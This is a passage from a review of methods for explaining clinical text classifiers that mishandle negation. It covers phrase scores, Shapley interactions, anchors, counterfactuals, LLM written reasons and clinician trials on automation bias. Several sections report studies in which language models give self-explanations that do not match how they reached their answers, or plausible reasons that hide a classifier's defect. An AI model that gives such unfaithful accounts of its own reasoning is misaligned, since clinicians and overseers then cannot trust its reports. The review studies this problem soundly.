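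Some of the marked evidence shows how a term can be separated from its context. For a code that records past nicotine dependence, one coder marked only "in the distant past", which does not mention smoking. In another example, from *MDACE*, the code's official description is "Thoracic aneurysm without mention of rupture". The coder marked "thoracic aortic aneurysm", since no phrase in a note can show that the note never mentions a rupture.

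The models had other weaknesses that affect how a display looks:

- They missed "HYPERBILIRUBINEMIA" in capitals, which the program had split into nine pieces.
- They often highlighted the same condition several times, such as "hypertension" in four places.
- They highlighted related drugs and conditions, such as "anxiety" as evidence for depression.

Whether the last of these is an error depends partly on who marked the evidence. Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, produced a new collection with an average of 2.4 marked passages per code, compared with 1.2 in *MDACE*. In one example, for a code that records long-term use of anti-clotting drugs, *MDACE* marks only "plavix", while the new collection also marks "aspirin", "clopidogrel" and a sentence saying that the patient declined a heart procedure because he wanted "no invasive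 procedures". An explanation that highlighted "aspirin" would therefore count as an error only under the *MDACE* marking.

Language models can now produce a code and a supporting quotation. In *From Documents to Spans* (2026), more than 98% of the quotations appeared word for word in the record. With the study's best training method, 74.5% overlapped with the coders' evidence, and 54.2% met a stricter standard in which the shared words made up more than half of all the words in the two passages combined. Exact quotation prevents a model from inventing evidence, but the quotation can still omit a negation, as when a model quotes only "pneumonia" from "no evidence of pneumonia".

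## Do phrases, rules, counterfactuals or written reasons convey context better?

A score for a single word cannot show that "not" cancels "at risk for fall", but a phrase score can show that the whole negated phrase adds nothing to the predicted risk. A counterfactual can show that deleting "not" changes the prediction. Written reasons from a language model are the easiest to read, but there is little evidence that they describe what a classifier did.

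Of the two invented classifiers introduced earlier, A ignores "not" in "not considered to be at risk for fall" and outputs 1 (high risk), while B handles the negation correctly and outputs 0 (low risk). R stands for the phrase "at risk for fall" and N for "not".

### Contextual decomposition

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, introduced contextual decomposition, which scores whole phrases in an LSTM. For a chosen phrase, the method splits every value h inside the network into two parts:

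h = β + γ

β is the part that comes only from the phrase, and γ is the part that involves other words. The value of β at the end of the network gives the phrase's score.

Words interact inside an LSTM because the network multiplies some of its values together. Contextual decomposition expands each product and includes in β only the terms that don't depend on words outside the phrase. Classifier B is also a product, R(1 − N), which expands to R − RN. R depends only on "at risk for fall", while −RN also depends on "not".

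| Chosen words | Terms that depend only on them | Score under B |
|---|---|---|
| "at risk for fall" | R | +1 |
| "not" | None | 0 |
| The full sentence | R − RN | 0 |

To measure the negation, Murdoch and colleagues subtract the scores of the parts from the score of the whole:

interaction = score(whole) − score(negated phrase) − score(negation cue)

For classifier B this is 0 − 1 − 0 = −1. For classifier A, which has only the term R, it is 1 − 1 − 0 = 0.

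The test used an LSTM trained on film reviews, from a collection in which people had also labelled individual phrases as positive or negative. It compared negations that make a phrase positive, such as "isn't a bad film", with negations that make it negative, such as "isn't very interesting". The interaction scores from contextual decomposition clearly separated the two groups, while the occlusion scores for the two groups overlapped around zero.

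In a restaurant-style review with the phrase "used to be my favorite", contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. Integrated gradients, occlusion and two other methods scored "favorite" as neutral or negative. Those scores may be correct, because "favorite" does make the full phrase more negative than "used to be" alone, but that effect is probably not what a reader wants to know.

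The test covers few of the negations in clinical notes. Murdoch and colleagues searched for eleven cues, including "not", "never", "lacks" and "nowhere". In one set of medical documents, "no", "denies", "without" and "not" made up almost 93% of negations, but only "not" is on their list.

### Building phrases into a hierarchy

A reader still needs to know which phrases to look at. Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*, extended contextual decomposition to other kinds of network and added a way to find the phrases:

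1. Score each word by itself.
2. Select the words or phrases with the highest priority.
3. Extend each selected phrase by one neighbouring word.
4. Rank the extended phrases by how much the new word changed the score.
5. Repeat until the phrases cover the whole text.

In their example, "very" and "good" first form the strongly positive phrase "very good", and "not" then turns it into the negative phrase "not very good". For classifier B, "considered to be at risk for fall" would score +1, and adding "not" would bring the score to 0. A display could show both steps, so a nurse would see that "not" cancels the +1.

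A hierarchy can also show where a network went wrong. In one film review, the LSTM correctly scored "a great ensemble cast" as positive and "n't lift this heartfelt enterprise out of the ordinary" as negative, but wrongly predicted a positive review when it combined the two phrases. In a clinical note, a hierarchy could show that a classifier had handled the nurse's denial correctly and raised the alert because of another sentence.

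HEDGE, the method in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (2020), starts with the whole text and splits one segment in two at each step, so the eight-word fall sentence takes seven splits to reach single words. *PE* (2024) notes that HEDGE neglects interactions between words that are not next to each other. This matters in a list such as "denies dizziness, chest pain, palpitations or falls", where a phrase of adjacent words that includes both "denies" and "falls" must also include the symptoms between them.

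*Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules* (2022) lets distant words join directly. This requires about n² scores for a text of n words, which is 64 for the fall sentence and more than 18 million for a record of 4,285 words. Computing each score with LIME or sampled Shapley values also takes many runs of the classifier.

### Scoring a phrase apart from its neighbours

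Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019) argue in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* that subtracting the parts' scores from the score of the whole makes sense only if each part's score doesn't depend on the other part. For example, under classifier B, occlusion gives 0 to "at risk for fall", −1 to "not" and 0 to the two together. The subtraction gives 0 − 0 − (−1) = +1, which has the opposite sign from the true interaction. The phrase scores 0 only because "not" is still in the sentence when the phrase is removed.

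Jin and colleagues show that contextual decomposition also fails this requirement, because its treatment of curved functions inside the network uses values from the surrounding words. Their alternative, Sampling and Occlusion, works with any classifier:

1. Keep the phrase and replace the words around it with alternatives from a language model.
2. Run the classifier with the phrase present and again with it masked.
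3. Repeat with other surroundings and average the differences.

With the researchers' settings of 20 samples and ten neighbouring words, each phrase takes 40 runs. For classifier B, the score of "at risk for fall" equals the share of sampled surroundings without "not". If the language model had learned from notes whose template puts "not" before the phrase 90% of the time, the score would be only +0.1. The score describes how the classifier treats the phrase on average, and Jin and colleagues accept that this makes it partly a global explanation.

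The table shows how closely each method's phrase scores correlate with human sentiment ratings of the same phrases from film reviews. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement.

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual decomposition | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| Hierarchical version by Singh and colleagues | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Occlusion | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Running the classifier on the phrase alone | 0.49 | 0.56 |
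| Gradient version of SHAP | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Sampling and Occlusion | 0.66 | 0.56 |

Contextual decomposition did worse on BERT than giving the classifier the phrase alone. The gradient version of SHAP, which scores single words, came close to the best result, probably because most phrases contain no negation. People gave the ratings, so a high correlation with them partly measures plausibility. If a classifier ignored "not", a faithful explanation of it would disagree with the human ratings for negated phrases.

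*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) adapts the method to transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT. In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu (2026) describe its use on a BERT model that predicts prostate cancer grade from pathology reports. The method identifies a group of attention heads that matter for the prediction, and the display shows the words that receive the most attention from those heads. The final output of the clinical version is therefore attention weights for single words, which cannot mark a negation as evidence against a label. Although Yu helped develop contextual decomposition, Sanchez and Yu still consider it unclear whether clinicians can reliably translate attention heads into medical reasons.

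### Shapley interactions

The Shapley interaction index, one of the methods that Jumelet and Zuidema tested, scores pairs of words without requiring them to be adjacent. For two words i and j, the formula is:

φᵢⱼ = Σ [|S|! · (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)!] · [v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of words that excludes both i and j, and v(S) is again the output when only the words in S are present. The second bracket is the basic measure of interaction from the tests on known classifiers.

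When "at risk for fall" counts as one feature, the only possible S is the empty set, with weight 1. The index then equals the basic measure, which is −1 for classifier B and 0 for classifier A. A classifier that responds too weakly to "not" and outputs 0.7 for the full sentence gets −0.3. The index therefore measures how much of the phrase's effect the negation removes.

The values are smaller when the classifier needs several separate words.

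| Words that B needs | "Not" with each of them | Each pair of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | – |
| 2 | −1/2 | +1/2 |
| 4 | −1/4 | +1/12 |

With four words, the strongest interactions all link "not" to a word it negates, whereas the ordinary Shapley value of each negated word is only +1/20. Under classifier A, every pair that includes "not" scores 0. A developer could use this list of interactions directly to find classifiers that ignore negation.

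It would be harder to show to a nurse. The fall sentence has 28 pairs of words, while a record of 4,285 words has about 9.2 million pairs and 13 billion groups of three. Calculating only the pairs within each sentence would leave about 24,000 if the sentences averaged 12 words. Jin and colleagues found that their results stopped improving once they varied enough neighbouring words, which supports the assumption that distant words seldom interact. But a heading such as "Patient denies:" can negate a whole list below it, and a program that scored each line separately would miss that.

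SPEX, which Sanchez and Yu also review, assumes that only a few combinations matter and uses techniques from signal processing to find them from a limited number of masked texts. On questions whose answers depend on facts from several documents, it was 20% more faithful than methods that score features separately. A later version, ProxySPEX, trains a set of decision trees to imitate the language model and searches the trees for interactions. It reached similar faithfulness with a tenth of the calls to the language model. Yu is also an author of both methods, but the review notes that researchers find combinations of words hard to interpret and that the tests covered only a handful of datasets.

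### Rules that are sufficient for a prediction

An anchor explains a single prediction with a rule that lists words sufficient to fix it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced the method in *Anchors* (2018). One of their examples is the review "This movie is not bad", where the rule is that "not" and "bad" together lead to a positive prediction. The skipgram rules by Sushil and colleagues instead summarise a classifier's behaviour over many documents.

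The method makes altered copies of the text, replacing some words at random, and measures two properties of a possible rule A:

precision(A) = P[f(z) = f(x), given that z contains the words in A]

coverage(A) = P[z contains the words in A]

Here f gives the predicted label, x is the original text and z is a random copy. The program searches for the rule with the most coverage among those whose precision is above a threshold, such as 95%.

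Suppose that each word of the fall sentence appears in half of the copies, and that both classifiers need all four words of "at risk for fall". For classifier A, the rule is that these four words lead to a high-risk prediction, with a precision of 100% and a coverage of 1/16, or about 6%. The rule describes the defect clearly, because the prediction stayed the same in copies with and without "not".

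The rule for classifier B is less helpful. B predicts a high risk only if all four words are kept and "not" is removed, which happens in 1 of 32 copies, so it predicts a low risk for 97% of the copies without any rule. With a threshold of 95%, the method would return an empty rule, meaning that the prediction is low risk whatever the text contains. With a threshold of 99%, it would return the rule that "not" leads to a low risk.

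A nurse could easily misapply that rule. The copies keep "not" in its original position, so a precision of 100% does not cover a note such as "did not sleep, at risk for fall", where "not" negates something else. Anchors are most useful for explaining an unusual prediction, such as an alert, and much less useful for explaining why there was no alert.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation is the smallest edit that changes the prediction:

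x* = argmin over x′ with f(x′) ≠ f(x) of d(x, x′)

The distance d might count the words that differ between the original text x and the edited text x′. For classifier B, the closest counterfactual deletes only "not", which raises the output from 0 to 1. The explanation could read, "The predicted risk would be high if the note did not contain 'not' in this sentence."

For classifier A, deleting "not" has no effect, so the smallest edit that changes the prediction has to break up the phrase, for example by replacing "fall" with "infection". That edit shows that the phrase caused the alert, but it does not directly show that the classifier ignored the negation. A display could make this clear by also reporting that deleting "not" left the risk unchanged.

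Anyone who can run the classifier can check a counterfactual by giving it the edited note and seeing whether the prediction changes. Word-importance scores have no test this simple. The check confirms only that the prediction changes, however, so an edit that rewrote the whole note could also pass.

Real classifiers output a probability and raise an alert when it exceeds a threshold. If mentions of sedatives have already triggered an alert, deleting "not" may raise the predicted risk from 70% to 80% without changing the label. A program that reports only edits that change the label would omit this one, even though the edit shows that the classifier responds to the negation. Reporting changes in probability would include such edits.

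The edited text also has to read naturally, or the classifier's output may reflect the broken text. Deleting the negation cue leaves natural text for some phrases but not for others.

| Original | After deleting the cue | A natural edit |
|---|---|---|
| "not considered to be at risk for fall" | "considered to be at risk for fall" | The same |
| "denies falls" | "falls" | "reports falls" |
| "negative for falls" | "falls" | "positive for falls" |
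| "NAD" (nothing abnormal discovered) | No separate cue to delete | A specific abnormal finding |

*Generating Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Deep Transformers in Financial Text Classification* (2020) describes a method that masks a whole phrase for editing if the phrase begins with a negative word. Masking the negated phrase in the fall sentence would lower classifier A's output from 1 to 0 and leave classifier B's at 0, which would distinguish the two. But a program that always treated the negated phrase as a unit would never delete "not" by itself, which is the most informative edit for classifier B.

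Finding the smallest edit takes little computation if deleting one word is enough, since a record of 4,285 words requires at most 4,285 deletions. Trying every pair of words would require about 9.2 million. A program that tested only the listed negation cues would need far fewer runs but would miss cues that are not on the list.

### Tagging negation before classification

Developers can also change the classifier's input. A separate program first finds the medical concepts in a note and marks those that are negated. "Fall risk" and "fall risk, negated" then become two features, each with its own score. If classifier B received these features, "fall risk" would score +1 and "fall risk, negated" would score 0, so nobody would need to divide credit between "not" and the phrase.

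Chaturvedi, Rashid and colleagues (2023) built such a system for type 2 diabetes in *Sequential Representation of Sparse Heterogeneous Data for Diabetes Risk Prediction*. They used cTAKES to turn notes into concept codes and put a minus sign before the code of each negated concept. Of the 10,621 patients in their data, 826 were later diagnosed with diabetes. The best classifier used the codes from up to ten visits and reached a macro F1 of 74.2%, compared with 68.2% for a logistic regression on the same kind of codes. The best classifier flagged 62.7% of the patients who developed diabetes, and 46.0% of all the patients it flagged developed the disease.

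The researchers then scored each concept with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through the network to divide the output among the features. "Prediabetes syndrome" counted strongly towards diabetes in one patient's heatmap, as did "unemployment" in another's. These names are easier to understand than fragments of words, and the display could show a minus sign with the name.

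The study does not show how much the minus signs helped, because it has no comparison with unmarked concepts. None of the ten strongest features it lists for the logistic regression is a negated concept. Chaturvedi and colleagues give no error rate for negation, but they do report other mistakes by cTAKES. The program labelled "Plan" as a disease and "today" as a medication. It also often read "DM2", which meant type 2 diabetes, as a muscle disease called myotonic dystrophy type 2, a serious error in a study of diabetes.

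Errors like these are hard to spot in an explanation. If the tagger misses "not", the classifier receives "fall risk" and correctly treats it as evidence of risk. A faithful explanation of the classifier then shows "fall risk", with no sign that the tagger made a mistake. Even an excellent tagger makes such errors in long records. The best model in the radiology test by Weng and colleagues found 99.5% of the negations written in words. At that rate, it would miss an average of one negation in a record with 200, with about a 63% chance of missing at least one.

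The tagger must also identify the right concept. If it recognises only "fall", it may turn "not considered to be at risk for fall" into "fall, negated". That tag means that no fall happened, but the nurse was describing the risk of one. Displays should therefore link each concept to the original sentence so that a reader can check the tag.

A correct tag can still get a surprising score. With the invented fall rates used earlier (2% when nurses record nothing about fall risk and 5% when they deny it), "fall risk, negated" would correctly raise the predicted risk by 3 percentage points. The display would colour the tag as evidence for a fall, but the reader would at least see that the nurse had denied the risk.

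### Language models that explain their own answers

A language model can write that "the nurse does not consider the patient at risk of falling, so this sentence does not support the alert". This conveys the context well. But if classifier A had raised the alert, the explanation would be false, because that sentence would have been A's basis for raising it. The explanation would describe how a sensible reader interprets the note, and would hide the classifier's defect.

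The problem remains when the same model makes the prediction and writes the explanation. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, tested this with five open models from the Llama2, Falcon and Mistral families. They asked each model to classify a text and then to explain its answer in one of three ways:

- **Counterfactual:** edit the text so that the answer would change.
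- **Important words:** list the words without which the model could not answer.
- **Redaction:** rewrite the text with those words blacked out.

They gave the model the edited text in a new session, without the earlier conversation. A counterfactual counted as faithful if the model now gave the requested answer, and the other two kinds of explanation counted as faithful if it answered "unknown".

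Whether an explanation was faithful depended on the model, the task and the kind of explanation, so a user could not have known in advance which ones to trust. For film reviews, counterfactuals were the most faithful kind for Llama2, lists of important words for Mistral, and redactions for Falcon 40B. The largest Llama2 model gave faithful counterfactuals for film reviews but not for the three other tasks. Its lists of important words were faithful for only two tasks, neither of them film reviews. Rewording the request made little difference.

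These models date from 2023, and current ones are far more capable, so the figures are a poor guide to how often a new model would fail. The test is still useful, but it does not cover free prose. Madsen and colleagues see no reason to trust prose more than the kinds of explanation they could check. They cite a 2023 study in which people found models' written explanations very convincing, but how convincing an explanation was did not correlate with how well it helped people predict the model's answers to similar questions.

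A minimal pair, two notes that differ by one word, can test some written reasons. If a model's written reason for giving little weight to fall risk is that the nurse denied it, deleting "not" from the note should raise the model's estimate. If the estimate stays the same, the reason was wrong.

### GPT-4o as an explainer of another classifier

*Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model* (2026) tested whether a language model could work out the reasons for a classifier's predictions. The classifier, BioLinkBERT, is a version of BERT trained on biomedical text, and it judged whether research articles used rigorous methods. The test used 200 articles, chosen to include many that the classifier was unsure about.

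GPT-4o could mask any tokens it chose and see the classifier's new output. The procedure had four steps:

1. Mask each token by itself.
2. Choose 10 to 30 combinations of tokens to mask, and repeat this ten times using the earlier results.
3. Define what "importance" means in light of the results.
4. Give every token a score, in batches of 20.

The researchers gave GPT-4o the tokens in one version of the test and only their position numbers in another. They then masked tokens in order of score and measured how far the probability of "rigorous" fell when they masked tokens with positive scores, and how far it rose when they masked those with negative scores. A larger average change means a more faithful ranking.

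| Explainer | Faithfulness | Correlation with SHAP scores |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.225 | 0.367 |
| SHAP, partition version | 0.222 | – |
| GPT-4o, shown the tokens | 0.029 | 0.004 |
| GPT-4o, given positions only | 0.025 | −0.031 |

GPT-4o did only slightly better than chance on this measure, because random scores, half positive and half negative, would average about zero. In both versions it scored "pilot" as evidence that a study was rigorous, contrary to SHAP, integrated gradients and the human reviewers' criteria. It was also the slowest method and cost about one US dollar per article.

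GPT-4o seems to have failed because it could not keep track of hundreds of numbers, which an ordinary program does without error. It had already received the result of masking each token, and it defined importance as the change in the predicted probability, so it could have matched occlusion by copying those changes into its answer. SHAP needed only 86 maskings for a text of 512 tokens.

The model was a November 2024 version of GPT-4o and was given no examples of good explanations, so a current model might do much better. The study also used research articles instead of clinical notes and did not test negation. Its results still support using a program to measure the effect of each edit and a language model only to put the results into words. For the fall sentence, the program should pass on the results for "not", the phrase and the full sentence. Given only a score of +1/2 for "at risk for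 fall", a language model might write that the patient's fall risk contributed to the prediction.

### Features inside language models

Researchers can also look for medical concepts in a model's internal values instead of relying on what it writes. In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (October 2026), Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues did this for eleven open models from the Qwen and Gemma families. They grouped discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV by main diagnosis into 17 broad ICD chapters, such as circulatory or respiratory diseases.

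They used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that translate a model's internal values into thousands of features, with only a few active at a time. For each chapter, they subtracted the average features of all other notes from the average features of its own notes. They call the resulting direction inside the model a clinical concept center. In the Qwen models, the best single feature for a chapter distinguished its notes from others with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.92.

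To check what activates these features, the researchers counted how many of the ten best features for each chapter responded to each of five kinds of text. The figures are for the Qwen models.

| Text | Active features out of ten |
|---|---|
| Full discharge note from the chapter | 10, by design |
| Name of a diagnosis alone | 2.0–2.7 |
| Title of the chapter | 1.3–2.9 |
| Note from a neighbouring chapter | 0.3–0.6 |
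| Sentences on geography, sport or food | 0.016 or fewer |

The features therefore respond to more than the name of a disease. But none of the five conditions tests negated mentions separately, so the study does not show whether "no pneumonia" activates the same features as "pneumonia". The researchers also averaged the internal values over the whole note to construct the directions, which mixes negated mentions with affirmed ones.

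Vaidyanathan and colleagues then strengthened the direction for the correct chapter while the model chose a diagnosis. In four of the Qwen models, this raised the probability of the correct answer by 4 to 7 percentage points. The effect was much smaller in the Gemma models, and for two of them the margin of error included zero, so the evidence that all eleven models use these directions is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper prints instructions to the models that pair eleven of the 17 chapter names with the wrong code ranges. For example, they list codes 390–459 under the sense organs, although the ICD uses them for circulatory diseases. If the experiments used the same list, some answers counted as correct may have been wrong.

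One model in the study shows why internal features could add something to written reasons. II-Medical-8B chose the same answer for about 98% of the notes, but its internal values clearly separated the chapters. Strengthening the correct direction raised the probability of the right answer from 6.2% to 13.5%. The model's answers, and any reasons it wrote for them, would not have shown how much information about the chapters its internal values contained.

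Zhou and colleagues found that small language models register "not" within the first few layers, which suggests that a feature for negated concepts may exist. A researcher could look for one by comparing the features that are active for "considered to be at risk for fall" and "not considered to be at risk for fall". A feature that responded equally to both would identify only the topic, and highlighting it would repeat the original problem. The 17 chapters would not be enough for this test, because the ICD records falls separately, as external causes of injury.

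## What do clinicians make of highlighted notes?

Clinicians tend to prefer written explanations to coloured words, but there is little experimental evidence that either reliably helps them spot a wrong prediction. None of the main studies tested a negated phrase coloured as a risk, so the best evidence on whether a nurse would notice this error comes from experiments with other kinds of error, mostly in medical images.

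### A survey of 32 clinicians

Hou and Wang recruited 32 American clinicians through a freelancing website, 25 of them nurses. They showed each participant four kinds of explanation for a BERT-based model that predicts whether an intensive care patient will die in hospital.

| Explanation | What the clinicians saw | Typical complaint |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Words coloured as evidence for death or for survival | Repeated words, or words from irrelevant parts of the note |
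| Attention | The 30% of words with the highest weights, in one colour | Words unrelated to the outcome |
| Similar patients | Three earlier patients with the predicted outcome | Patients not similar enough |
| Written reasons | GPT-4's top three reasons for and against the prediction | Weak reasons and jargon |

Fifteen participants preferred the written reasons and twelve preferred LIME. Nobody ranked attention first, and 21 participants said its highlights were not very relevant. Several objected to coloured words such as "of" and "with", and one of them called these words "random".

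Participants were also most likely to say that the written reasons increased their confidence (18 agreed, compared with 12 for LIME). But GPT-4 worked from the note and the predicted outcome, without access to the model's calculations, so it could only suggest reasons that would fit the prediction.

Fourteen participants liked LIME's highlights because words such as "intubated" and "unresponsive" matched their own thinking. This makes the highlights plausible, but they may not be faithful to how the classifier made its prediction. Two participants wanted fewer repeated highlights of the same word, which are likely when LIME gives each distinct word one score for the whole note.

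The survey cannot show how readers handle a misleading highlight, because Hou and Wang screened the examples to exclude any with obviously incorrect or irrelevant information. An example that highlighted a denied symptom as a sign of death would probably have been excluded. They also asked for opinions and did not test whether participants could tell right predictions from wrong ones.

On a ward, nobody would screen the explanations. The model was right for 87.9% of test patients, so about one explanation in eight would accompany a wrong prediction. Predicting survival for every patient would have been slightly more accurate, at 89.6%.

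### Judging patients from whole sentences

Highlighting whole sentences usually keeps a negation cue next to the words it negates. In *Explainable Clinical Decision Support from Text*, Feng, Shaib and Rudzicz (2020) tested this kind of display with one physician. Their model gave each sentence in a patient's notes an attention weight, and they selected up to 20 sentences with the highest weights. The physician read these one at a time, and after each either predicted whether the patient had died in intensive care or asked for the next.

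| Patients | Cases | Correct, of those concluded | Sentences read when correct | Sentences read when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Died | 119 | 69.2% | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Survived | 136 | 96.3% | 3.5 | 8.2 |

The physician reached a conclusion in 98.5% of the 255 cases and was right in 82.7% of those. The 82.7% figure is the simple average of the two groups' accuracies, and counting every case equally gives 83.7%. The physician failed to predict about 36 deaths but wrongly expected only about five survivors to die.

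Feng and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the model finds the most relevant information. But they did not compare the selected sentences with random ones or with the full notes, so it is unknown how much the selection helped. They also used only cases that the model had predicted correctly. If a model wrongly predicts death and selects the most alarming sentences, a physician who reads only those sentences may well agree with the prediction.

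The physician commented that an apparently poor condition can mean opposite outcomes depending on the patient's other conditions, so even a full sentence can mislead without the rest of the note. For example, "Not considered to be at risk for fall" is much less reassuring if the next entry records a new sedative. Feng and colleagues suggest showing the full document with the important sentences highlighted.

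In another test, the physician saw the model's prediction and judged whether each selected sentence helped to explain it. A sentence counted as helpful if it supported the predicted outcome. The physician rated 61.7% of the sentences as helpful for patients who died and 82.7% for those who survived. A denied complication offered as evidence of death should have counted as unhelpful, but the paper does not report such sentences separately.

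### Do explanations expose wrong predictions?

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reports that, in earlier clinical research, almost every type of explanation changed how much weight clinicians gave to AI advice but did not necessarily help them tell good advice from bad. Following wrong advice too readily is called automation bias.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a large trial in which 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed patients who had respiratory failure, using their records and chest X-rays. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the AI models, for example to predict pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps of the X-ray areas that had influenced the prediction. The biased models' heatmaps highlighted plainly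 irrelevant areas, such as bones, which gave these participants an obvious chance to notice the fault.

Without AI, the participants were right 73% of the time. The Hospitalist reports that the biased predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them. Most of the drop therefore remained with heatmaps, although the researchers had expected participants to notice the irrelevant areas and disregard the predictions.

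Other experiments have measured what an explanation adds to a prediction. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists improved slightly overall when they saw explanations, by 0.29 standard deviations, but 20 of them did worse. An earlier study of a similar system, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found no significant gain among 116 participants. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which explanations produced no significant gain for 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans.

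| Task | Accuracy with the prediction alone | Accuracy with an explanation too | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory failure, standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% | +1.5 |
| Respiratory failure, biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% | +2.2 |
| Melanoma, 76 dermatologists | 79.9% | 82.7% | +2.8 |
| Brain scans, 35 neurosurgeons | 87.7% | 88.5% | +0.8 |

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* reports an experiment on choosing antidepressants. Some of its explanations listed the patient features behind a recommendation, which makes them closer to word-importance scores. Clinicians chose correctly 26.2% of the time when they saw a wrong recommendation with such an explanation, compared with 35.7% when they saw no recommendation. This difference of 0.28 standard deviations combines the effects of the wrong advice and the explanation, so it does not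 prove that the explanation itself did harm.

Some evidence points the other way. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, which concerns genetic syndromes, wrong predictions lowered participants' confidence more when accompanied by an explanation. The uncertainty was large, and the paper calls for a study with more participants.

### Written reasons and wrong advice

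In *Fool Me Once*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested whether the explanations people prefer are also the ones that help them. They asked 85 doctors and medical students to judge 80 chest X-rays each, with AI advice that was right 70% of the time. Each participant saw 20 cases with no explanation, 20 with a heatmap, 20 with written reasons and 20 with both.

Participants liked written reasons best and ranked heatmaps below no explanation. They thought the model with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with written reasons, although the researchers had made both equally accurate. But when the advice was wrong, participants were right less often with written reasons alone than with heatmaps (by 6.2 percentage points) or with both together (by 7.3 points).

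Written reasons did better in a newer experiment. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. Those shown step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4 were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those given a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

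Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. Their figures support this only in comparison with a third format, a list of five possible diagnoses. Radiologists followed wrong advice in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and in 25.0% to 30.6% with the plain diagnosis. The gain over the plain diagnosis seems to have come from radiologists following correct advice slightly more often when they saw the reasoning, and from GPT-4 itself being right more often with that format (80% of cases, compared with 75%). When the researchers kept only the cases where all formats were equally right or wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect.

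### When a bad highlight is useful

Kayser and colleagues also had radiologists rate how much correct clinical information each explanation contained. They then sorted the cases into four types by whether the explanation and the advice were each good or bad. The fall examples in the table are invented.

| Type | Fall alert | What the display colours | Likely effect on a nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revealing | Wrong | "at risk for fall" in the sentence that denies it | Doubts the alert, correctly |
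| Confusing | Right, because of other evidence | The same denied phrase | Doubts the alert, wrongly |
| Misleading | Wrong | "unsteady" and "sedated" | Trusts the alert, wrongly |
| Convincing | Right | "fell twice this week" | Trusts the alert, correctly |

Heatmaps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points in the confusing and misleading cases, compared with no explanation. Heatmaps combined with written reasons raised it by 6.3 points in the revealing and convincing cases. An absurd highlight can therefore help if the prediction is also wrong.

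However, the highlight reveals the problem only if the nurse sees that it is absurd. If the display lists "at risk for fall" without the rest of the sentence, the phrase looks like good evidence and misleads the nurse. Even with the full sentence, the nurse might miss the problem, as many clinicians did with the irrelevant heatmaps. Spotting a "not" may be easier than judging a heatmap, but none of the experiments discussed here tested this.

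Hospitals could instead withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians who were deciding how to treat acute respiratory failure. Seeing inaccurate predictions made clinicians less accurate, and withholding those predictions restored part of the lost accuracy. However, it also made clinicians more likely to leave patients untreated when they needed treatment. A nurse might similarly take the absence of a fall alert as reassurance.

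### Should anyone explain single predictions?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that explanations can help people understand a model in general but not judge a single case. According to the summary in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025), their reason is that users often cannot tell whether an explanation of one case is sensible, so they rely on intuition. The critics also argue that even a perfect account of how a model reached its output does not show that the output is true.

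Ghassemi had already set out an alternative in a 2020 talk. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, she proposed using explanations to audit models for flaws and biases, and telling doctors when a model is likely to be wrong. She cited an experiment in which people caught fewer of a model's obvious errors when they could see its formula than when they couldn't.

Cinà and colleagues reply that the objection applies mainly to images. A single pixel means nothing by itself, so a doctor who sees a kidney highlighted in an image cannot tell whether the model recognised it as a kidney. But a glucose value in a health record has a clear meaning, so a doctor can judge whether it should matter to the prediction.

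Words in a note are somewhere in between. A nurse knows what "fall" means but needs the rest of the sentence to know what it implies about the patient, whereas a glucose value can be interpreted by itself. When a display colours a risk that the sentence negates, the nurse can see that something is odd but has to make the kind of guess the critics warn about: whether the classifier ignored "not" or the explanation method divided importance badly among the words.

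Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) argue in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the model's reasoning, since doctors already rely on colleagues whose explanations do not match how they reached a judgement. They cite an experiment in which heatmaps made radiologists 4.7 points more accurate at finding lung lesions, and another in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input.

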